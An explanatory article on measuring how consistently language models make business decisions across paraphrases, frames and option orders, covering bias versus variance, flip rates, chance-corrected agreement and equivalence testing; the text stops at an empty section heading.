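# Consistency of language-model decisions across wordings and business settings, and why stable answers can still be biased

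## What consistency, reliability and bias mean for a model's decisions

Companies use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to help choose suppliers, set order quantities, screen job applicants and rate investments. A common check is to reword a case, or move it to another line of business, and see whether the model's decision stays the same. If it does, the model is consistent. A highly consistent model can still be badly biased, because bias is measured against an outside standard, such as the correct answer, rather than against the model's other answers.

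The newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in inventory management, illustrates these terms. A shop must decide how many units of a product to buy before the season starts, without knowing what demand will be. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to three language models in *Large Language Newsvendor*. In one version, a unit costs 9 francs and sells for 12, unsold units are worth nothing, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. The model must choose the order quantity that maximizes profit.

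This problem has a best answer. One more unit earns 3 francs if it sells and loses 9 if it does not, so it is worth buying as long as the chance of its staying on the shelf is below 3 in 12. In general, the best order is the quantity at which

P(demand ≤ order) = (price − cost) / price

Here the right-hand side is 0.25, and a quarter of the way through the range from 1 to 300 lies 75.

Suppose someone gives a model this case in three wordings. The shop wording is the one above. The loss wording replaces the price and the cost with two penalties, 3 francs of forgone profit for each unit of demand the shop cannot meet and 9 francs for each unit left over. The model must then find the order with the smallest expected loss. The clinic wording is about vaccine doses that expire at the end of the season, with the same cost, revenue and demand as the shop. The best order is 75 in all three.

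The number the model returns is its *decision*, though in other cases a decision may be an option or a ranking. A short written case that ends in a decision question is a *vignette*. The loss and clinic wordings are *variants* of the shop wording. Like a plain paraphrase, they change the prompt in a way that should not change the right answer. The loss wording is also a different *frame*, a logically equivalent description of the same options. The two descriptions are equivalent because profit equals 3 francs per unit demanded minus the two penalties, and the shop's order doesn't affect demand. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, put the newsvendor problem in both a profit frame and a loss frame. The best-known example of framing comes from psychology, where a programme that saves 200 of 600 people is the same as one under which 400 die. Chen, Kirshner and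 colleagues, in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, rewrote it for a stockroom, as 200 units sold or 400 units lost. The clinic wording changes the *domain context*, the setting in which the same decision structure appears.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls a model reliable may mean that it repeats its answer when the same prompt is run again, that it gives the same answer to every variant of the prompt, or that its answer is correct. These are separate properties, so each needs its own test.

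*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a model agrees with itself when it gets the identical prompt again. It differs a good deal between recent models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions in the role of 340 real respondents, ten times for each respondent. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement between runs, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or 0.98 on both. These scores don't depend on the respondents' actual answers, so a model could score 1 by giving the same wrong answer for each respondent all ten times.

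Agreement across variants is harder to isolate, because a model whose answers vary from run to run will also vary between wordings, even if the wording has no effect. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in a task of sorting texts by emotion. The score of one leading model, GPT-6 Luna, had a standard deviation of 0.008 across prompt variants and 0.009 between two runs of the same variant, so rewording changed the score no more than repeating the same prompt did. For the far smaller Qwen3.5-2B, wording made a significant difference on nine of ten test sets. These scores are averages over many texts, so they can stay level while individual decisions change in opposite directions.

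Terminology varies between authors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" only for stability across repeated runs and "robustness" for stability under rewording. In its wider sense, consistency covers both. They distinguish both from accuracy. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gets the top score for consistent outcomes whether it succeeds on every run of a task or fails on every run. They measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the original ones, so a model that is right a fifth of the time on both also gets the top score.

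A language model's answers vary for two main reasons. The first is chance. The model writes its answer in small pieces, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Software then usually draws one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that, in practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. The second reason is that the probabilities depend on the whole text of the prompt, including parts that a human reader would ignore. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts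 to Constructs*, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

### Reliability and validity in psychometrics

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological testing, drew these distinctions long before language models existed. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as how consistent scores are across occasions, editions of the test, or the people who mark it. Rerunning a prompt corresponds to a new occasion, and rewording it to a new edition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, add that no definition of a repetition is correct for all purposes, so whoever runs the study decides which conditions may change, and the measured reliability depends on that choice. The choice can matter a great deal for language models, so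 calling one reliable or unreliable is meaningless without naming what changed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that most models gave acceptably similar answers to alternate forms of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, but that Llama 3.1 8B kept its answer on only 28% of the racism items when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options.

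The American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies define validity in their *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014) as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A model's decisions are valid to the extent that they track what they are supposed to track, which here is the most profitable order.

Classical test theory explains why reliability does not detect bias. It defines a "true score" as the average over many repetitions, and measurement error as the distance of a single score from that average. The true score need not be correct. A model that orders about 60 units every time has a true score of about 60, and its 15-unit shortfall from the correct order does not count as measurement error. Lee and Harris state that bias can reduce validity but does not affect reliability. Bias can even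 raise a reliability coefficient if its size differs from case to case and an analyst includes those differences in the calculation, because they then count as genuine differences between cases.

Low reliability limits validity. Lin gives the standard result that the correlation between a measure and whatever it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same wrong reading, its maximum, every time. Correlation also does not detect constant errors, which matter in business. A model that ordered exactly 15 units too few in every case would correlate perfectly with the best orders and still lose money on each one.

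### Bias and the norms behind it

*Bias* is a systematic deviation from a stated norm, meaning one that remains after averaging. A single order of 60 might be chance, but an average of 60 over many runs and wordings is not. Liu and colleagues measure bias as the order minus the best order, which would be −15 units here, or as that difference divided by the best order, which would be −20%. They can use the correct answer as their norm only because the newsvendor problem has one.

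Other tests judge answers by a rule of rational choice, which governs how answers fit together but may not determine any single answer. Chen and colleagues, who tested the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describe an importer who knows that exactly one of three fruits will become popular. Mangosteen has a one-third chance, and durian and rambutan share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. The first question offers mangosteen or durian, and the second offers mangosteen with rambutan or durian with rambutan. Choosing mangosteen in the first and durian with rambutan in the second feels cautious, since both choices have known odds. But the first choice makes sense only if durian is less likely than mangosteen to become popular, and the second only if it is more likely. No set of probabilities supports both choices unless the two fruits are equally likely.

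Equal treatment requires that two applicants with the same qualifications get the same rating, whatever their names suggest about sex or ethnic origin. This requirement is separate from correctness. A model that rates every applicant ten points too low treats them equally, while a model whose errors average to zero may be rating men too high and women too low.

Many business decisions, such as how much risk to take, have no single right answer. Chen and colleagues offer a choice between two inventory orders. The smaller order earns a profit of $5,500 if demand is high and $4,500 if it is low, while the larger earns $9,000 or $1,000. High and low demand are equally likely, so both orders average $5,000. A firm with thin reserves has good reason to prefer the smaller order, and a firm that can absorb a bad season may be indifferent. Studies often call risk aversion a bias, but a steady preference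 for the safer order is a bias only if judged by the norm of maximising expected profit, which not every firm accepts.

The model can still be biased here, relative to other norms. In a second version of the same case, the larger order brings $9,500 when demand is high, so it averages $5,250. If the firm has told the model to maximise expected profit, choosing the smaller order departs from that instruction. If the model takes the gamble when outcomes are described as sales made but refuses it when the same outcomes are described as sales lost, the two answers together break a rule of rational choice, although either alone would be defensible. And a model that advised caution to managers with women's names and boldness to managers with men's names would violate the norm of equal treatment, whichever advice was better.

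Such arguments hold only if the variants are equivalent. Chen and colleagues also present the risk choice as a lottery and as a nurse-staffing plan. The lottery pays less than ten dollars, and a sensible person may gamble with five dollars but not with five thousand. The staffing plan turns profits into costs and labels the safer option B instead of A. If a model answers these versions differently, the business setting is only one possible cause, and the difference is not necessarily a mistake.

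### Splitting error into bias and variance

Where the right answer is a number, a short identity shows how bias and inconsistency add up to total error. Take a model's orders for several wordings of one case. Call each order x, their average m and the best order b. The error x − b is the sum of two distances: x − m, from the order to the model's own average, and m − b, from that average to the best order. Square the sum and average it over the orders. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − b), averages to zero, because distances from an average always cancel out. That leaves

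mean squared error = (m − b)² + average of (x − m)²

or squared bias plus variance. Two imaginary models, each given the shop, loss and clinic wordings, show what this means in practice:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 59, 60, 61 | 65, 75, 85 |
| Average order | 60 | 75 |
| Squared bias | 225 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.7 | 66.7 |
| Mean squared error | 225.7 | 66.7 |
| Average expected profit (francs) | 109.2 | 112.7 |

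Model A would pass almost any consistency check, since its orders never differ by more than two units. But its error is more than three times that of model B, and nearly all of it is bias. Squaring the errors suits this problem because of how earnings depend on the order. An order of q units earns q(151 − q)/50 francs on average, which comes to 114 francs at 75 units and falls almost exactly with the square of the distance from there. Model A therefore also earns less on average than model B, despite being more consistent.

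Model B's spread is also a fault, and it costs the shop a little over a franc per season. But anyone can detect it without knowing the best order, because three different answers to the same question cannot all be right. Model A's error is harder to detect because its answers agree. Rewording the case reveals only the variance term. Calculating the bias term requires b, which a company asking a model how much to order usually does not know. Averaging a model's answers also removes only the variance, so it brings model B to 75 but leaves model A at 60.

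Norman and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested 21 models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and measured test-retest reliability for 16 of them. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992. It also had the largest *position bias*, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Every pair was shown in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would have picked each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its verdicts slightly less often, with a reliability of 0.977, but was off by only 4 points.

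## How consistency across variants is scored

Variance can measure the consistency of numerical decisions, such as order quantities, but many business decisions are choices, such as whether to approve a supplier. To score the consistency of choices, a tester runs every variant of every case, converts each reply into one of a fixed set of decisions, and compares the decisions.

### From replies to decisions

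One run per wording is rarely enough, because the tester cannot tell whether a different answer came from the wording or from chance. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a study of ethical decisions, ran each wording 30 times. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead removed most of the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable next piece of text. This method needs fewer runs, but it hides how close a decision was. A model with a 51% chance of approving a supplier and one with a 99% chance would both return "approve" every time.

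Some replies contain no usable decision. Elkins and Chun told the models to put "agree" or "disagree" in a fixed field, but could not parse 3,705 of 43,680 replies and treated them as missing data. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, gave invalid answers their own label, "N/A". If a model decides under one wording and refuses under another, the two replies count as a disagreement when the refusal has its own label, but the refusal is left out of the comparison when it is treated as missing.

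Formatting errors can also be mistaken for changed decisions. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older model, sort survey answers by political issue. Agreement across paraphrased prompts rose sharply once they removed replies in the wrong format. Removing such replies made little difference in another task, predicting votes from short voter profiles, so the decisions themselves were unstable there.

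The score also depends on how finely the tester sorts the answers. Faghih and colleagues scored school maths problems once as right or wrong and once by the number given. For Llama 3 8B, two randomly chosen wordings of a problem differed in correctness 17% of the time and in the number given 29% of the time. The second figure is higher because two wordings can produce different wrong answers to the same problem. Some early measures tracked only how accuracy changed between prompts, so, as *POSIX* (2024) points out, they cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time.

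### Flip rate and unanimity

Suppose a company asks a model to approve or reject ten suppliers, using three wordings of the same question:

| Number of suppliers | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | reject | reject | reject |
| 1 | approve | approve | reject |
| 1 | approve | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | approve | approve |

The *flip rate* compares two variants:

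flip rate = cases with different decisions / all cases

Wordings 1 and 2 lead to different decisions on 2 of the 10 suppliers, or 20%. One supplier loses its approval under wording 2 and another gains approval. Both wordings approve seven suppliers, so a tester who compared only the totals would find no difference.

With more than two variants, a simple summary is the share of cases that get one answer throughout:

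unanimous share = cases with the same decision under every variant / all cases

In this example, the share of cases that get the same decision under all three wordings is 7 in 10. Adding a fourth wording could lower this share but cannot raise it, so two models' shares are comparable only if both models were tested on the same variants.

### Correcting for chance

High agreement can arise without consistent judgment of the cases. Suppose a model approves 90% of applicants in each of two runs, but picks them at random each time. The probability that both runs approve a given applicant is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both reject the applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The runs therefore agree on 82% of applicants, although the decisions are unrelated to the applicants' merits.

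Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of *chance-corrected agreement*, subtracts what two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals would show:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the random approvals, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. For the suppliers, wordings 1 and 2 agree on 80% of cases, and chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.52. The correction can be large. In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 model judges, raw agreement with human verdicts on one benchmark exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points.

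Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of variants or runs:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of answers to the same case. Expected disagreement is the average across all pairs of answers, whichever cases they belong to. In the supplier table, two answers about the same supplier differ 20% of the time, and two answers drawn from all 30 differ 46% of the time, so alpha is 0.57. For numerical decisions, the tester can replace "same or different" with the squared difference, so that orders of 59 and 61 units count as nearly the same. Alpha can also be calculated when some answers are missing.

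Barrie and colleagues calculate alpha twice, once treating repeated runs of one prompt as if they were different human raters and once treating paraphrases that way. They take 0.8 as a rough sign of strong agreement, following a convention for human raters, but don't treat it as a required minimum.

Chance-corrected scores become erratic when nearly all decisions are the same, a weakness of alpha that *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) also notes. Suppose a model rejects one applicant in a hundred under each of two wordings. If both wordings reject the same applicant, kappa is 1. If they reject different applicants, they still agree on the other 98, but kappa drops to −0.01. If the model approves everyone under both wordings, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. A tester should therefore also report the flip rate, which is the share of applicants whose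 outcome depends on the wording. Kappa shows whether the wordings agree more often than their rejection rates alone would produce.

### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

The flip rate includes run-to-run variation. Suppose a model approves a supplier in 50% of runs under one wording and 70% under another. A run of one wording will disagree with a run of the other 50% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. But two runs of the first wording also disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of the second disagree 42% of the time. Disagreement within wordings therefore averages 46%, and changing the wording adds only 4 percentage points. For a yes-or-no decision, this excess always equals the square of the gap between the two approval rates, here 0.2² = 0.04.

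The effect is easier to see in a comparison of the two answer distributions. Their *total variation distance* is

distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |share under wording 1 − share under wording 2|

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the gap between the rates, here 0.20. If the model can also refer a supplier to a human, and its shares for approve, reject and refer move from 50, 30 and 20% to 70, 20 and 10%, the distance is again ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. A fifth of the answers would have to change to turn the first distribution into the second. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) prefers this distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, partly because the divergence has no upper limit.

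Errica and colleagues use the same distance, but to compare different texts from one category, and they call the result "consistency". They measure the effect of rewording with "sensitivity", for which they average a case's answer distributions over 30 rephrasings and calculate the entropy of the result. The score is scaled so that 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means an even spread over all possible answers. Sensitivity can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it requires nearly deterministic runs, so they set the temperature to zero. Otherwise a model that chose uniformly at random among the possible answers under every wording would score 1, even though the wording had no effect.

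### The Syntactic Variation Index

Answers are harder to compare when some variants reverse the question. If one variant says a company should drop a supplier and another says it should not, replying "agree" to both gives opposite decisions. Elkins and Chun handle this with "logical polarity normalisation", which converts each reply into support for or opposition to the action.

In one scenario, a repairman who cannot afford his daughter's surgery could rob a store. The model must agree or disagree with one of four proposals. The table shows the converted replies of a model that always opposes the robbery and of a model that agrees with every proposal. A 1 means the reply counts as endorsing the robbery.

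| Proposal | Always opposes the robbery | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Rob the store | disagree → 0 | agree → 1 |
| Do not rob the store | agree → 0 | agree → 0 |
| Save the daughter even if it means robbery | disagree → 0 | agree → 1 |
| Do not save the daughter if it means robbery | agree → 0 | agree → 0 |
| Syntactic Variation Index | 0 | 1 |

Without the conversion, the first model would look erratic and the second perfectly consistent. Elkins and Chun then calculate the share of the 30 runs that endorse the action under each proposal, and define

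Syntactic Variation Index = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

A model that always endorsed the robbery would also score 0. Elkins and Chun call a score below 0.2 robust and a score of at least 0.5 highly fragile.

The index has two weaknesses. First, the conversion treats disagreeing with "should not" as agreeing with "should". Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can reject both statements without contradiction, but would be recorded as opposing the action once and endorsing it once. This matters more for ordinary business choices, where several options are often acceptable, than for robbery. Second, the gap between the highest and lowest of four rates is almost never zero, even if the wording has no effect. A model that endorses an action half the time under every proposal, with 30 runs each, will have an average index of about 0.19 from chance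 alone, just under the limit for "robust". Elkins and Chun therefore also use Cochran's Q, which tests whether several rates differ by more than chance would explain.

### Averages and worst cases

When the correct answers are known, a tester can also measure accuracy across variants, but the result depends heavily on how the variants are combined. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 76.3% of the questions correctly in the original wording and averaged 73.7% over all wordings. It answered only 58.5% of the questions correctly in every wording, and 85.7% in at least one.

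A model's average accuracy only loosely limits the share of cases it gets right on every variant. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of ten variants. If it always fails on the same tenth of the cases, it gets 90% of cases right on all ten variants. If its errors are independent across variants, that share falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it fails on a different tenth of the cases in each variant, the share is zero. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports results near the bottom of this range. Its nine models averaged 52 to 61% on yes-or-no questions but answered every version correctly for 0% of cases.

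The average is the better guide if each user asks once, in an unpredictable wording. The stricter score matters more if a mistake has serious consequences or if people can try several wordings until they get the answer they want. However, it doesn't identify consistent errors, because it counts a case as a failure whether one answer in ten is wrong or all ten are wrong in the same way. The unanimous share distinguishes these two cases.

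### Why "no significant difference" does not show consistency

Testers often compare two wordings with a significance test and call the model consistent if the result is not significant. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. A non-significant result may mean the wordings have the same effect, or that there were too few runs to detect a difference.

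In the earlier supplier example, the model approves the supplier 50% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other, so 30 runs of each should give about 15 and 21 approvals. But if the first wording produces 15, the difference is significant on a standard test only if the second produces at least 23. The test's *statistical power*, the probability that it detects a real difference, is only about 35% here, so the tester would miss the 20-point gap about two times in three. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, takes about 93 runs per wording.

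With enough runs, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter in practice. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two trivially different wordings. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 runs of each wording, the difference was highly significant, but whether a gap of about 8 percentage points matters depends on how the answers will be used.

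*Equivalence testing* deals with both problems. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless in practice, and then tries to show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points, one test must rule out a true difference of −10 or lower, and the other must rule out a true difference of +10 or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester concludes that the wordings are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), for example, the interval for the difference between two systems' ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale, inside a margin of 0.25.

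A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin of an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, using a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored well enough to compare passed, although four had significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

The choice of margin needs a justification, because any two results count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences between its stronger and weaker groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. A company could instead base its margin on how large a shift in its approval rate would change its costs or its treatment of applicants.

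Showing that two wordings produce equivalent decisions takes far more data than most consistency checks collect. If a model approves a supplier in 15 of 30 runs under each wording, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates is still −21 to +21 points. If the true approval rate is 50% under both wordings, an equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs about 430 runs per wording to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

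Equivalent totals can also hide flips in opposite directions, as with the seven approvals under wordings 1 and 2, so the tester needs a limit on the flip rate too. If none of the cases flips in a small random sample of 30, the true flip rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

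## Effects of paraphrase, format and option order

A change in a model's decision between two wordings proves an error only if both wordings ask the same question. A careless paraphrase can change the question, a problem researchers call *meaning drift*. Suppose a company wants suppliers that deliver within ten working days, and a paraphrase drops the word "working". A supplier that needs twelve calendar days meets the original requirement but not the new one. A model that accepts this supplier under the original wording and rejects it under the paraphrase is right both times, but the change would still count as an inconsistency in the flip rate.

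### How testers write and check paraphrases

Large tests need thousands of paraphrases, so a language model usually writes them. In a study of factual and mathematical questions, Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to change either the structure of a question, for example by reordering its clauses, or its tone, for example by making it more casual. They then discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because a near-copy hardly tests a model. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. Finally, they used a smaller model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to check that the paraphrase and the original each followed from the other. Checking one direction would not be enough, because a paraphrase that drops a condition often still follows from the original.

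Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small share of flawed paraphrases matters if a model must answer every wording correctly to get credit. GSM8K problems had 8.4 paraphrases each on average, so if 7.6% of paraphrases changed the meaning, independently of one another, about half the problems would have at least one flawed paraphrase.

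### How often paraphrases change answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. One of the strongest, GPT-4.1, scored much lower on TruthfulQA when it had to be right in every wording, as the previous section showed. Its scores also fell on the other three sets of questions:

| Questions | Right in original wording | Average over all wordings | Right in every wording |
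|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

Average accuracy fell by at most 4.3 points, but the share of questions that GPT-4.1 got right in every wording was 10 to 24 points below its ordinary accuracy. The small model Qwen 3 1.7B got 16.9% of TruthfulQA right in the original wording, and also 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across wordings. The scores matched because gains and losses cancelled out. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, for example where the model was right in the original wording and wrong in most others.

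Larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 32B got 70% of TruthfulQA questions right in every wording, up from 44% without it.

Meaning drift probably explains part of the large gap on GSM8K. Ten of the models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, got at least 94% of the problems right in the original wording, but only 67% to 74% of the problems right in every wording. If the same flawed paraphrases caused errors in every model, we would expect a range this narrow. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning also lost 24 points on these school problems but only 6 on the harder MATH-500.

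Flawed paraphrases may account for much of the inconsistency measured in strong models, but for little of it in weak ones. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted, which raised human agreement to about 97.7%. The share of problems on which the original wording's result differed from the most common result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the weaker Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Even with the stricter check, models got substantially more problems right in at least one wording than in every wording.

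*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70 to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

Lunardi and colleagues have indirect evidence that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, and each added paraphrase produced more distinct answers. But accuracy could also match if the two paraphrases were equally flawed, and a paraphrase that changed the question would also produce new answers. The researchers call for manual checks.

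Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this may be because models memorised older benchmarks during training. Flawed paraphrases would also lower scores, because answers are marked against the key for the original question. Memorisation cannot fully explain the changed answers, because some changed from wrong to right. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 failed in the original wording, it got 13.5% right in most wordings.

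Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the more consistent ones were also more accurate (correlation 0.79), but among smaller models the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Six of the 34 models averaged 24% accuracy, no better than guessing among four options. Four of these six had identical scores on all six benchmarks. This would happen if each model always picked the same option number, or if the scoring software recorded the same option whenever it could not read a reply. Either way, the model would look perfectly consistent, because the paraphrases left the order of the options unchanged.

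### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Early studies reported very large effects from trivial changes of format. Sclar and others (2023, cited by Faghih and colleagues) found that changes in prompt formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers.

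One common scoring method measures how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each option's label, such as "A" or "B", and records the most likely label as the answer, without generating a full reply. This works if the prompt leads straight to a label. But if the prompt asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", the reply would begin with "I", and the label probabilities at that point may indicate little about the model's choice.

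Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions, option labels and answer formats. Under label scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead read each full reply and compared it with the correct answer, the standard deviation dropped to half a point. On competition maths, fixed scoring rules that recognised different ways of writing the same number gave results about as stable as those from a model judge.

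This is strong evidence that some reported swings in accuracy came from bad scoring, but individual answers still changed between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the replies. On the same science questions, Gemma 2 was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others for 14% of questions, even though its average accuracy barely moved. Across all six benchmarks, results changed for 27% of the sampled questions, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, for 48%. The templates left the wording of the questions unchanged, so the study does not measure the effect of rewording them.

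Faghih and colleagues largely avoid the scoring problem. They let models answer freely, treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and accepted a grade on factual questions only if at least three of four model judges agreed. Lunardi and colleagues avoid it only in part. They kept the instructions and answer format fixed, which should stop format errors from varying much between paraphrases, but they took the most likely next token as the answer. Their near-chance scores could therefore reflect unreadable replies as well as wrong choices.

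### Option order in decision models

A newer kind of system, the *typed decision model*, takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each one. It doesn't write a reply, so there is no text to misread. TypeSafe released the first such model, Jev, in September 2026, and OpenAI released another, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, in October.

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, compared four decision models with three ordinary language models. In their main task, a model had to assign a row of data, such as a blood donor's record, to one of several classes. They sent each request again unchanged, to measure run-to-run variation, and then sent it with the options in reverse order. The table shows how many of the 3,481 row classifications changed:

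| Model | Type | Same request again | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision model | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Jev | decision model | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Kev-27B | decision model | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Clef | decision model | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | language model | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | language model | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | language model | 0.4% | 26.8% |

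GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the same answers when the same prompts were repeated, but almost a quarter of its classifications changed when the options were reordered. Across the study's three tasks, 92 to 100% of these changes were to the option that now came first. Even among classifications to which the model had given a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed. Its overall score, which weights all classes equally, fell only from 61.2 to 60.1 out of 100.

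Jev and Kev-27B were much less sensitive to order. Clef's result doesn't measure the model's own sensitivity to order, because its software sorts the options before the model receives them. The ordinary GPT-6 Luna ran at temperature 1, so many of its answers changed by chance, and reversing the options added almost nothing to that variation.

Other studies confirm that decision models differ widely in how much option order affects them. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) asked models to pick the right software tool from a list. Moving the correct tool from first to tenth place cut the accuracy of GPT-6 Luna Decisions from 80% to 67%, while Jev's rose from 78% to 80%. Jev does, however, slightly favour options near the top of a list. On questions about stereotypes, *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) found that it gave average probabilities of 0.347, 0.333 and 0.320 to the first,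 second and third options. Order also affects decisions about images. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), reversing the options changed 3.5% to 36% of answers on most test sets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions.

The effect of option order grows with the number of options. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-8B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Shuffling the options changed 4.7% of its answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were twenty. They also had the model rate each option alone, to remove the effect of order. Shuffling the full list changed more than a third of the answers when the best option's share of these ratings was below 0.8, but only 7% when it was at least 0.999. The model was uncertain more often when it had more options, and order could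 change its choice when it was uncertain.

Huang and colleagues then built a method whose results don't depend on the order of the options. It rates each option alone, keeps the few with the highest ratings, and compares those in several orders so that each takes every position once. On two open models, this eliminated all flips from reordering, and average accuracy was 69%, against 68% for showing the full list once. Picking the option with the best individual rating also eliminated all flips, but it was right only 63% of the time. A company that looked only at order consistency would rate these two methods equally, and would choose individual ratings over the full list even though the full list was more accurate.

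### Changing the format of the data

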